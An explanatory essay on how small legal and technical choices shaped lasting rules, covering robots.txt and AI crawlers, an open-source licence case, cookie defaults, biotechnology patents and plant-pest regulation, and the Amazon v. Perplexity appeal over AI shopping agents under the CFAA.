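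Neither law mentions robots.txt, but a code of practice that the European Commission published on 10 July 2025 does. Companies that sign it promise that their crawlers will follow robots.txt as specified in RFC 9309. Signing is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta declined. The same two lines may therefore legally reserve an owner's rights in Paris but be only a request in New York.

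German courts have been deciding what else qualifies. In December 2025 an appeals court in Hamburg considered a picture agency's ban on automated copying, written in ordinary prose in its terms of use. The court found no proof that software could have recognised and acted on such a sentence in 2021, when the copying took place. A plain text file in a known location is therefore much safer for an owner than a ban written in prose.

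But robots.txt suits this purpose poorly, because the directive gives rights to authors, while whoever runs the server controls the file. A photographer whose pictures appear on a newspaper's website cannot write the newspaper's robots.txt. AI companies have eased another difficulty by giving their crawlers different names for different purposes, so a site can refuse OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, and still admit its search crawler, OAI-SearchBot. Of the 18 start-ups that blocked a training crawler, 15 blocked no AI search crawlers. This arrangement depends on each company choosing to keep its crawlers separate and publish their names.

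### The attempt to standardise AI preferences

The IETF set up a working group in early 2025 to let owners state what they allow. The IETF reported that at a meeting in Brussels that April, the group's members agreed to begin with a very simple vocabulary and to attach it to pages through robots.txt and the hidden headers sent with each page. Under its charter, published on the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page, the group is also to develop a method for reconciling contradictory statements. It is not designing any means of enforcement, which robots.txt also lacked.

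The working group struggled to agree on even a simple vocabulary. A final call for objections ended without consensus, and by March 2026 the chairs were proposing a "Minimum Viable Product", according to the IETF's summary. They had removed many of the contentious terms, but the IETF's minutes record little progress between meetings. The *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* show members still discussing how detailed the preferences should be, and what happens when an owner's public statement conflicts with a private licence. By July the draft on attaching preferences to pages had expired, although the target date for both that document and the vocabulary was August. Keller and Thomson (2026) issued a new draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* on 19 August, which will expire in February 2027 unless the group replaces or publishes it.

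One reason for the deadlock may be that the stakes are higher than in 1994. The European code also commits its signatories to later versions of robots.txt, provided the IETF shows they are workable. Wording that engineers agree on could therefore become a condition of doing business in Europe without another vote by any legislature.

Brewster Kahle, who founded the Internet Archive, objects to this. In *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law*, Kahle (2025) wrote to the working group eight days after the code came out and asked it to leave AI out of the standard. His best argument is that the file often doesn't reflect what the owner wants. For example, a technician adds a line to deal with a temporary problem and nobody removes it. Kahle describes a deputy librarian at the Library of Congress who tried to get a block on a collection of public-domain material removed and could not, even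 though the block was contrary to the library's own policy. Large platforms raise a similar problem, because one company's file applies to everything posted there by millions of people.

Kahle has an interest in the outcome, since the Archive stopped obeying these files years ago and a legal duty to obey them would threaten its work. His evidence is still good, and it suggests that a line in the file should be easy to challenge or override, for example for libraries and archives. It is a weaker argument for doing nothing, because European law already calls for a machine-readable signal. If the IETF does not define one, AI companies and website owners will use whatever is available. The obvious candidate is Content-Signal, which Cloudflare wrote on its own.

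### A licence that a court was willing to enforce

Open-source licences also began as a convention among programmers. The author publishes code that anyone may use, change and share if they follow certain terms, such as keeping the author's name on it. For years American lawyers were unsure what would happen if someone ignored those terms, because the author had charged nothing and lost no sales.

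The answer came from a dispute over software for controlling model trains. Robert Jacobsen, a physicist in California, ran a volunteer project that wrote such software. Matthew Katzer, who sold a competing product, claimed that the project infringed his patent and demanded payment. Jacobsen sued in 2006 to have the patent declared invalid. He then discovered that Katzer's company had copied some of the project's files into its own product without the authors' names, the copyright notices or an explanation of the changes, all of which the licence required.

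The outcome depended on whether these terms were conditions or promises. Someone who breaks a promise in a licence owes compensation for breach of contract, but someone who breaks a condition has no permission to copy and so infringes copyright. The difference matters for free software because financial loss is hard to prove. The trial court treated the terms as promises and refused to order Katzer to stop. In August 2008 the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit disagreed. It noted that the licence allowed copying "provided that" the user did certain things, and that this phrase usually creates a condition under California law. It also recognised that people who give software away can have economic reasons, such as building a reputation or getting improvements from strangers.

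Jacobsen himself won little. In 2009 the trial judge again refused him an injunction, for lack of evidence of actual harm, and the following year Katzer paid $100,000 to settle. The precedent is also weaker than its fame suggests, because the Federal Circuit's reading of copyright law does not bind the regional courts of appeals. It heard the appeal only because the case had begun with patents. Lawyers rely on the decision because it is well reasoned and few other appeal courts have faced the question.

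The dispute was small, and the trial court's ruling shows that it could have gone the other way. But its importance is easy to overstate. A court in Munich had enforced another open-source licence in 2004, and if Jacobsen had lost, licence drafters could have rewritten popular licences with clearer conditions. Moving existing code to the new licences would have been harder, since large projects have thousands of contributors who would each have had to agree.

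Jacobsen, unlike Ziff Davis, could rely on a text that granted permission. Copyright forbids copying software without a licence, a rule that dates back to the Copyright Office's decision in 1964, so a court enforcing the licence terms only has to decide how far the permission extends. RFC 9309 states that its rules are not a form of authorisation, so Ziff Davis had to argue instead that they controlled access like a lock.

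### A default that defeated a written standard

A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in the browser, which sends it back on later visits. Netscape introduced cookies in 1994 so that sites could remember, for example, what a shopper had put in a basket. But a web page can include material from another server, such as an advertising company's, and that server can set a cookie too. When the reader visits another site with an advertisement from the same company, the browser returns the cookie, and the company learns that the same person has visited both sites. This is called a third-party cookie. Netscape's browser accepted them without prompting the user, and few users knew that cookies existed.

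The IETF took up the matter in 1995. David Kristol of Bell Laboratories and Lou Montulli, the Netscape engineer who had invented cookies, wrote its standard of February 1997. To guard against the danger, the standard called for browsers to reject third-party cookies unless the user had chosen to accept them. Netscape and Microsoft, whose browsers nearly everyone used, continued to accept them by default. By then advertising companies had built their businesses on cookies and did not want the default to change. The IETF repeated its advice in 2000 to no effect, and in 2011 a new standard left the decision to browser makers.

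Robots.txt succeeded in the same years, although it was no more enforceable than the cookie standard. Crawler developers had to change their software in 1994, but they had written the rule themselves. To follow the cookie standard, two browser makers would have had to change a default that had shipped more than two years earlier, and the change would have broken other companies' products.

European legislators later tried to fix the result without changing the default. Since a 2009 amendment to the EU's privacy rules, websites have needed a visitor's consent for most cookies, which is why so many pages open with a banner. Visitors are now asked to decide on each site separately, rather than once in their browser settings.

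Another default was possible. Apple's Safari has restricted third-party cookies since its release in 2003 and has blocked them entirely since 2020. Google said in 2020 that Chrome, by far the most popular browser, would do the same within two years. Advertisers objected that this would strengthen Google's own advertising business, and Britain's competition regulator began supervising the plan. After several delays, Google announced in April 2025 that it would keep the existing settings. A different choice by Netscape would have made tracking harder to start and left fewer companies with a reason to defend it, although companies could still have tracked people through their accounts or the peculiarities of their devices.

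### What gives a convention legal force

These conventions gained legal force when they gave people a way to exercise a right they already had, not because they were widely followed. Almost every major search engine obeyed robots.txt for decades, and an American court still called it a request. Open-source licences became enforceable because programmers already held copyright in their code, and the licences set the terms for using it. Robots.txt gained some legal force in Europe after the 2019 directive gave owners a right to refuse and they needed a way to express it. American website owners have no equally clear right to keep crawlers off public pages, so a judge there has little legal basis for enforcing the file. That could change quickly if courts decide that training on copyrighted works requires permission, since publishers and AI companies would then need an easy way to signal it.

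Without such a right, a convention lasts only while the people who must follow it gain more from compliance than they lose. Search engines gained from following robots.txt, but companies that want training data often lose by it. Anyone who controls a point that all the traffic passes through can replace such a convention. Netscape and Microsoft controlled the browser and could ignore the IETF on cookies. Cloudflare controls the route to millions of websites and could change the default for new customers who state no preference, without consulting crawler operators.

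Koster's proposal was as small as any decision in the table of cases, and its framework has lasted. A rule that crawlers needed permission in advance would have suited administrators, but search engines could hardly have worked if every site had to act first, and the people who wrote crawlers would not have agreed to it. The decision to regulate only visits, and not what happens to the pages afterwards, was much less inevitable. Nobody in 1994 had a reason to argue about later use, and the IETF has now spent more than a year trying to add rules for it.

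## Old statutes are applied to engineered organisms: patents, plant pests and laboratory rules

Congress has never passed a general law on genetic engineering. After scientists learned to move genes between organisms in the early 1970s, American judges and officials handled the results with powers they already had. The statutes they used included a patent law whose key words date from 1793 and a 1957 act against plant pests.

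### The oil-eating bacterium

Crude oil is a mixture, and each natural strain of oil-eating bacteria can digest only part of it. People who treated a spill had to use several strains at once, and only some of those survived. Ananda Chakrabarty, a microbiologist at General Electric, put four plasmids (small pieces of DNA separate from a cell's chromosomes) into one *Pseudomonas* bacterium, so that a single strain could break down four components of oil. He transferred whole plasmids between bacteria, without gene splicing.

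Chakrabarty applied for a patent in 1972. The examiner allowed his claims to the method and to a floating material, such as straw, that carried the bacteria, but refused the claims to the bacteria themselves. The examiner considered them products of nature and thought the law did not allow patents on living things in any case. The Patent Office's appeal board dropped the first objection, because no natural *Pseudomonas* has two such plasmids, but upheld the second. A specialist appeals court then sided with Chakrabarty, and the government took the case to the Supreme Court.

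U.S. patent law allows patents on any new and useful "process, machine, manufacture, or composition of matter". The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980) that a genetically engineered bacterium qualified. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for the majority that Congress had deliberately chosen broad words, and he quoted 1952 committee reports saying that patents could cover "anything under the sun that is made by man". He read the law as distinguishing products of nature from human inventions, whether or not the inventions were alive.

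Justice William Brennan's dissent relied on two later statutes. In 1930 Congress created special rights for plants that growers reproduce by grafting or cuttings, and in 1970 it created them for plants grown from seed. The 1970 act expressly excluded bacteria. Brennan argued that neither act would have been necessary if ordinary patents already covered living things.

Burger answered that plant breeders had faced two particular obstacles. The first was that a new flower was hard to describe precisely in words. The second was a minor decision of 1889, in which the Commissioner of Patents refused a patent on fibre from pine needles. Officials came to treat that ruling as their general position that plants, even those people had bred, were natural products. *Patenting Life* (Kevles, 2002) recounts that nurserymen first asked Congress for plant patents in 1906 and got them 24 years later.

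Brennan probably described more accurately what members of Congress believed. But they had not written that belief into the patent statute, and the Patent Office had not followed it consistently. The office gave Louis Pasteur a patent on purified yeast in 1873 and granted two patents on living micro-organisms in 1967 and 1968.

The dispute grew over eight years. When General Electric announced the microbe, Time's *Environment* column presented it as a better way to clean up oil spills. By 1980, the biotechnology company Genentech, the drug manufacturers' association and the University of California had all filed briefs, and hundreds of other patent applications depended on the result, according to Asimov Press. Opponents quoted Nobel laureates on the dangers of genetic research. Burger replied that Congress and the executive should deal with such dangers, and that refusing patents would not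 stop the research.

General Electric apparently never sold the bacterium. The biotechnology magazine GEN (2011) reports that companies still use microbes to clean up pollution on a large scale, but that the business never became the major industry its supporters expected in the 1980s.

### Patents on plants and animals

The Patent Office extended the ruling beyond bacteria. Its appeal board accepted ordinary patents on plants in 1985, and in 1987 the Office announced that it would consider animals. In 1988 it granted Harvard University a patent on a mouse engineered to develop cancer. Congress held hearings on animal patents in 1987 but did not stop the patents. In 2011 it wrote an exception into the law, but only for human organisms.

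The 1970 act lets farmers save seed from a protected variety and replant it, but an ordinary patent does not. In 2001 the Supreme Court confirmed that seed companies could get ordinary patents on plants, and in 2013 it ruled against an Indiana farmer who had grown patented soybeans from saved seed.

The effect on investment is harder to establish. Genentech went public four months after the ruling, and its share price more than doubled on the first day. But investors had been backing the company since 1976, and it had already produced human insulin in bacteria. Burger noted that much research had gone ahead before anyone knew whether patents would be available. Brennan pointed out that the patents on Chakrabarty's methods would stand whatever the Court decided. A patent on the organism was still worth more, because a rival with a sample could grow it without using the patented methods.

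If one more justice had joined Brennan, Congress would probably have given engineered microbes some protection, as it had done twice for plants. Both plant statutes were limited, so the new right might have been narrower than a patent. The result would likely have been similar for computer programs if the Copyright Office had refused to register them in 1964.

### Myriad and the Harvard mouse

The Patent Office also granted patents on human genes for about thirty years. Myriad Genetics held patents on two genes, BRCA1 and BRCA2. Mutations in these genes greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and Myriad used its patents to stop other laboratories from testing patients for them. The company argued that it had isolated the genes from the rest of the DNA, and that an isolated gene does not exist in nature.

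In 2013 the Supreme Court unanimously held in *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics* that separating a gene from its surrounding genetic material is not an invention, however useful the discovery. Myriad could still patent complementary DNA, a laboratory-made version that leaves out the stretches a cell does not use to build a protein. Other laboratories announced their own BRCA tests within days of the ruling.

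Myriad asked the justices to respect the Patent Office's long practice, on which many companies had relied. The justices declined, partly because Congress had never endorsed the practice and the federal government had argued against it in the case. An office's practice evidently carries less weight without the support from Congress that the appeals court found in *Thaler*, the case about the AI-made picture. The *Myriad* decision left *Chakrabarty* intact and relied on its distinction between natural products and inventions.

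Canada's experience suggests that the American result was not inevitable. Its patent statute uses almost the same words, but in December 2002 the Supreme Court of Canada decided, also by five votes to four, that the Harvard mouse was neither a "manufacture" nor a "composition of matter". The majority thought Parliament should decide whether to extend patent law so far.

This is strong evidence that American courts could have excluded animals. It is weaker evidence that they could have excluded Chakrabarty's bacterium, because the Canadian patent office had accepted single-celled organisms since 1982 and the court did not change that practice. The practical difference also shrank quickly. In 2004 the same court held, again by five to four, that a farmer who knowingly grew canola containing Monsanto's patented gene had infringed the patent, although Monsanto could not patent the plant itself.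 A biotechnology company in Canada can therefore control many uses of a plant by patenting its modified genes and cells.

### Laboratory rules as a condition of funding

In a footnote to *Chakrabarty*, Burger mentioned that the government had already acted on the risks of genetic research. He meant the guidelines that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had issued in 1976.

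Scientists themselves had asked for rules. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly urged colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 150 people met the following February at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk.

The NIH guidelines set out four grades of laboratory, from an ordinary bench to a sealed facility with airlocks. They also required each institution to have a committee to check proposed experiments. The NIH had no general power to regulate science, so it made compliance a condition of its grants. A university that broke the rules could lose its funding, but a company that paid for its own research had no legal duty to follow them. Members of Congress introduced bills in 1977 to cover everyone, but none passed. Most companies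 said they would comply voluntarily, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines binding on all laboratories there.

The NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1978 and several more times after that, as scientists gained experience and the feared accidents did not happen, but the committees remained. They now have at least five members each, including two with no other connection to the institution, and they also review trials of gene therapy in patients. A system of review was evidently easier to keep than a list of prohibitions, because committees can approve more experiments as opinions change without having to be abolished.

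Asilomar fails the test of smallness. Leading scientists had halted part of their own field, reporters attended the meeting, and a Senate subcommittee held hearings on genetic engineering the same year. The decision to work through grants and local committees attracted less attention, and it has had a longer effect than most of the precautions that the scientists debated. (The 14-day limit on growing human embryos also began with an advisory committee rather than a statute.)

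### The 1986 framework and the plant-pest rule

The guidelines were poorly suited to outdoor experiments. In 1983 the NIH approved a field test of an engineered bacterium meant to protect crops from frost. A federal judge stopped the test the next year because the NIH had not properly studied the test's environmental effects.

In 1986 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which assigned products to agencies under laws they already enforced. The Agriculture Department handles risks to plants, the Environmental Protection Agency handles pesticides, including those produced by engineered plants, and the Food and Drug Administration handles food and animal feed. All three may need to review the same crop. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026),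 a central principle of the framework is that agencies should regulate a product based on its characteristics and risks rather than the process that created it.

The Agriculture Department's rule soon departed from that principle. Its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) had power over plant pests, which are organisms that injure plants or cause disease in them. In 1987 it used this power to require permission to move or plant an engineered organism if a pest had supplied some of the DNA, received the new DNA, or carried it into the cell. APHIS could also regulate an organism it had other reason to believe was a pest.

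At first the plant-pest rule covered nearly every engineered crop, because scientists usually delivered new genes with *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants by inserting its own DNA into their cells. Once scientists could shoot DNA into cells on tiny metal particles, developers could avoid the rule by using this method with DNA from organisms that weren't plant pests.

The Scotts Company and Monsanto developed a creeping bentgrass for golf courses that survives the weedkiller glyphosate. Its added DNA included sequences from *Agrobacterium*, so the companies needed permission for field tests. The grass spread beyond a test site in Oregon, and in 2007 Scotts agreed to pay a $500,000 penalty. APHIS released the bentgrass from regulation in 2017 after a full environmental impact statement, according to APHIS's *USDA Announces Deregulation of GE Creeping Bentgrass*.

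Scotts also developed a Kentucky bluegrass that survives the same weedkiller. ISAAA's *Kentucky Bluegrass* (2011) explains that the resistance gene came from thale cress, a small weed that is not a plant pest. Scotts wrote to APHIS that the grass met none of the criteria for oversight, and in July 2011 the agency agreed. The department also refused a petition to restrict the bluegrass as a noxious weed. The Cornucopia Institute, a farm-policy group critical of engineered crops, called the decisions "little-noted" in *A Hole in the Regulation of GMOs that Kudzu Could Fit Through* (2014), when Scotts employees were about to plant the grass at home.

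People worried that both grasses might spread and be hard to remove because they resisted a common weedkiller. The plant-pest rule did not address this worry in either case. APHIS regulated the bentgrass because of the source of some of its DNA, and once the agency concluded that the grass was not a plant pest, it had to stop regulating it.

### How the old rule came back

APHIS rejected its own test in *Movement of Certain Genetically Engineered Organisms* (2020), which explains that, in three decades of reviews, using a plant pest to engineer a plant had not made the plant a pest risk. Newer methods that used no pest could still produce a plant that posed a pest risk. In 2017, the agency had withdrawn an earlier proposal to replace the rule after many commenters found the proposal too burdensome.

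The 2020 rule was the first complete revision since 1987. It exempted plants with certain small genetic changes that conventional breeding could produce, such as a deletion or a single altered DNA letter. For other plants, APHIS looked at the new trait and how it worked. The Congressional Research Service says the agency reported that some reviews took about 41 days on average. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, objected that most engineered and gene-edited plants would now "escape any oversight".

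Farm and environmental groups sued, and on 2 December 2024 Judge James Donato of the federal trial court in northern California struck the rule down. APHIS had said for more than a decade that it should also use its power over noxious weeds, a power that might have covered a plant like the bluegrass. Hess, in *New court ruling overturns USDA rule on genetic engineering in plants*, quotes the judge's complaint that the final rule did the opposite "without so much as a mention" of the agency's earlier concerns. Donato also found that APHIS had not addressed conflicting scientific evidence about the exemption for changes that breeders could have made.

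The decision was not retroactive, so plants that had already received exemptions kept them. There were at least 99, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms*. Otherwise, the older regulations came back into force, and APHIS restarted its procedures under them in stages between January and March 2025.

Donato had ruled that APHIS explained the new rule badly, and he did not need to decide whether the old one was any good. But when an American court strikes down a regulation, the previous version usually returns. This gives old rules an advantage regardless of their quality, because only the replacement still has to survive a lawsuit.

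The USDA still wants to change its separate rule for engineered organisms. In May 2026 its *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) said that decades of reviews had revealed no distinct set of risks from engineered plants. It asked whether APHIS should drop the separate rule and regulate engineered organisms under its general regulations for plant pests. In June the agency sent the White House an interim rule with new exemptions, including one for products it had already reviewed and released, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (2026).

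Developers still petition under the old procedure, and APHIS announced a new petition for an engineered corn on 9 November. The agency has made the procedure lighter by arguing that it has no legal duty to study the environmental effects of granting a petition, as it did for the bentgrass. In August 2026 it deregulated an American chestnut engineered to tolerate the blight fungus, a plant pest (Bergeson, 2026, *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance*). The developers had spent years showing that the tree was not itself a plant pest.

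### The case for and against using existing law

Speed is the main argument for using an existing statute. APHIS had a rule in force a year after the framework appeared because it already had inspectors and a permit system. It also revised the rule as it learned, six times between 1988 and 2005, for example to add a quicker procedure for lower-risk field tests. Congress might have taken years to pass a law and then left it unchanged. The NIH relaxed its guidelines after two years, and a 1976 statute with the same precautions would have been harder to loosen.

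The main argument against applying old statutes to new technologies is that the law then covers new products by accident. Officials can consider only the harms the statute's drafters had in mind, and developers can design products to avoid a test that has little to do with risk. Congress is also under no pressure to write a better law if the old one works well enough. American courts face a similar choice as they apply a 1986 computer-crime statute to AI agents.

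A new law can have the same defect, though. The European Union passed a law for genetically modified organisms in 1990 and replaced it in 2001. In 2018 the EU's highest court held that the 2001 law covers plants made with new gene-editing methods, even though it exempts older methods that change DNA at random with radiation or chemicals. European regulators therefore also have to treat similar plants differently because of how scientists made them.

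Whether a statute's purpose fits a new technology matters more than the statute's age. Patent law rewards inventions, and Chakrabarty had invented something, so the main dispute was over how far Congress had meant patent protection to extend. The plant-pest statute fit much less well, because most engineered crops are not pests and the main objections to them concern other harms.

The plant-pest rule is also a better example than *Chakrabarty* of a small decision with lasting effects. It was a technical regulation about permits. Europe chose a different approach within three years, and American developers were still petitioning under the rule 39 years later.

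## A court decides who is acting when an AI agent visits a website

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as searching an online shop and placing an order. When an agent opens a website, the visitor could be the person who gave the instruction or the company that runs the agent. In a dispute between Amazon and the AI start-up Perplexity, a federal appeals court decided in August 2026 that the visitor was the person. The judges applied the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an anti-hacking law that Congress passed in 1986, three years before Tim Berners-Lee proposed the web.

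### What counts as breaking in

The CFAA makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization and lets victims sue. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a company that sues must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer, lacked authorization or exceeded it, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The Act does not define "access" or "authorization", so courts have had to decide whether a website can shut out a visitor who uses a customer's valid password.

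*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) was about a company that let people see their accounts on several social networks in one place. Users gave it their Facebook passwords, and it used their accounts to send their friends invitations to its own site. Facebook sent the company a letter ordering it to stop, but it continued. As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains, the court held that access after such a letter was unauthorized even though the users had permitted it. The judges compared the company to a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun, where the bank can turn him away despite the friend's permission.

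In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that a police sergeant had not violated the CFAA by looking up a licence plate in a police database for money. The search broke his department's rules, but he was entitled to use the database. Under the Court's "gate" test, a violation depends on whether someone may enter a computer system, or a part of one, and not on why they do so.

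A customer's agent doesn't clearly match either of these cases. The customer's password gives it access, which helps the agent's maker, but *Power Ventures* suggests that Amazon can revoke that access by sending a letter.

### Amazon's complaint about Comet

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to find batteries on Amazon, the Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, and the browser carries them out. If the user is logged in, the Assistant can also order the batteries.

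Amazon's main objection was that the Assistant did not identify itself. Browsers send websites a line of text, called a user-agent string, that names the software making the request. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise the agent and block it. In 1993, web administrators had similarly asked crawler operators to identify their crawlers.

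In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) also complained that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords and payment details, and that Comet did not offer to add products to a customer's existing delivery. Perplexity replied in a blog post, quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), that login details stay on the user's device and that Amazon really wanted to keep showing people advertisements. Both statements about passwords can be true, because a company may reserve the right to collect data that it does not collect.

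Amazon sued Perplexity in San Francisco on 4 November, arguing that a trespass is no less unlawful when it involves "code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*, 2025).

### Two courts, two answers

On 9 March 2026 the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a court can make before trial if the plaintiff is likely to win. The injunction required Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon customers' accounts. She followed *Power Ventures*, reasoning mainly that a customer's permission was not Amazon's permission and that Amazon had told Perplexity to stop, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the appeals court paused the injunction before it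 took effect.

The same appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, had decided *Power Ventures*. At the hearing in June, one of its judges worried about the "unintended consequences" of applying such an old law (Riley, 2026, *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI*). On 4 August the court lifted the injunction.

The appeal judges decided that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers, so they never reached the question of authorization, on which Chesney had concentrated. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which they held means a person or a company. The Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help, because only the user's browser exchanged data with Amazon. Perplexity's servers exchanged data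 only with the user's computer. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the company's own systems had sent messages directly through Facebook.

The judges also relied on the principle that courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the accused, which had helped Zenith in 1926. They feared that Amazon's theory could make ordinary people who use agents into criminals. A similar California law defines access more broadly, but the judges thought Amazon would probably lose under that law too, because it still depends on which person gained or caused access.

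Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the judges either. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price, but the judges found this weak and abstract. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

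This reasoning is weakest on the question of control. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) recounts that Perplexity compared the Assistant to the browser feature that fills in a saved address. That feature only enters what the user has already supplied, whereas Perplexity's servers work out how to carry out the user's request. Amazon argued that this made the Assistant's actions Perplexity's own. The court could reasonably have said that both the user and Perplexity had accessed the site, just as two people can commit one burglary. Its simpler answer suits a criminal statute better than it would suit a dispute over who should pay for a mistake.

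### What remains open

The judges found only that Amazon was unlikely to win its anti-hacking claims on the evidence so far. They did not decide whether Perplexity had authorization, whether Amazon had lost $5,000, or whether Perplexity might be liable under contract or tort law (the law of civil wrongs, such as negligence and trespass). They wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

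Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The case then went back to the trial court, where Amazon filed a new version of its complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeal judges something inconsistent with its own servers' activity. If Amazon can prove that Perplexity's servers did communicate directly with its own, the August ruling will no longer fit the facts of the case.

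The day before, Amazon had started blocking Muse, Meta's new agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a message that an unauthorized agent violated the conditions of use they had agreed to. Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that the agent can use passwords without seeing them. Constantin points out that Amazon relied on contract law in both disputes rather than the law against hacking.

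### An agent that works while its user is asleep

Suppose a customer tells an agent to keep the kitchen stocked and then switches off their computer. The agent runs on its developer's servers, and at three in the morning it logs in to a shop, compares prices and buys coffee.

The agent is still not a person, so that part of the August reasoning still applies. But the developer's servers now communicate directly with the shop's, as the defendant's did in *Power Ventures*, rather than through a browser on the customer's computer. If a court decides that the developer accessed the shop's computers, it must then decide whether that access was authorized, a question the Ninth Circuit avoided. A shop that had already sent a letter refusing the agent would be in a strong position, because *Power Ventures* is still good law.

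It is also harder to say that the customer intentionally accessed a particular shop, as the CFAA requires. A customer who asks for a stocked kitchen, rather than for batteries from Amazon, may not know which shops the agent visited. The court expressly said that the result might be different for an agent that is more autonomous or communicates more directly with a website.

One can still reasonably argue that the customer is the one acting. Goldman, in comments on McCarthy's article, recalls the *Cablevision* case, in which a company stored television programmes on its own equipment for customers who wanted to record them. The court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. If who presses the button matters more than where the machine is, a customer who instructs a remote agent might also be the one acting. But a Cablevision customer chose each programme, while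 the kitchen agent's owner leaves most of the choices to the software.

Goldman also mentions a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won against RMG, a company whose software let brokers buy scarce tickets quickly. RMG may have helped its customers avoid Ticketmaster's blocks, though the facts are unclear. A company that gives its customers this much help could look like the one acting, but nobody knows how much help it takes to cross that line.

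### Who gains from each answer

The ruling lets users choose their own shopping assistant, but it also makes them responsible for it. EFF, which supported Perplexity in court, welcomed the ruling partly because Amazon's theory could have exposed users to criminal charges. That risk now looks small for people using their own accounts, since *Van Buren* makes it hard to treat breaking a rule about use as hacking. The contractual risk is greater, because if the agent's visit is the user's visit, the user broke Amazon's terms, and Amazon could close the account.

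Shops want to decide which agents they deal with. Amazon compares agents to food-delivery apps, which respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison works only if the agent is a separate business, which is the point in dispute. The agent may instead be more like the customer's own phone, which a restaurant has no say over.

Amazon also has money at stake. It earned $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to FashionUnited's *US judge bans AI bot from shopping on Amazon*, and advertisers may pay less to reach customers who let software choose. It has its own shopping chatbot, Rufus, and has tested a feature that buys from other companies' websites, as PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* reports. A right to refuse outside agents would help Amazon steer customers towards its own shopping tools. Its security concerns may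 still be valid, but these interests are a reason to ask for better evidence than the appeal judges received.

Under the ruling, a small company that makes agents doesn't need permission from every website before launching a product. EFF argues that large companies too often use the CFAA against newcomers. But the ruling can also help a large company such as Meta, and it doesn't help a rival that identifies its agent openly, because a shop can block that agent while one that looks like an ordinary browser gets in. News publishers have a similar problem, because a subscriber's agent could read and copy articles behind a paywall. Their trade group, News/Media Alliance (2026), filed a brief for Amazon.

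### From shopping to other acts

The dispute was fairly prominent, with a huge company on one side and outside groups filing briefs for both. But the appeal depended on the route that data takes between three computers, which few customers would notice. The trial judge had decided the question differently, so another answer was possible.

The August ruling is the first by a federal appeals court on agents under the CFAA. Its interpretation of "access" binds trial judges in the nine western states, where many AI companies are based. Courts elsewhere may adopt it too, as they did with *Zeran*. In *Who's Really at the Keyboard*, the retail lawyers Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) already call the decision "an early and influential guidepost".

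Companies may also design products to fit the ruling. An agent that works through the user's computer now carries less legal risk than one that contacts websites from its maker's servers, so developers have a reason to build the first kind even where it works less well. More agents would then resemble the Assistant, and later courts would find the ruling easier to apply.

Lawyers could then use the same idea outside computer crime. If an agent sends an insulting email, deletes a client's files or places an unwanted order, its maker can argue that the agent is a tool and that the user acted. Contract law already tends to treat purchases this way. Under a uniform law that nearly every American state has adopted, an automated program can make a binding contract for the person using it, even if nobody reviewed the order.

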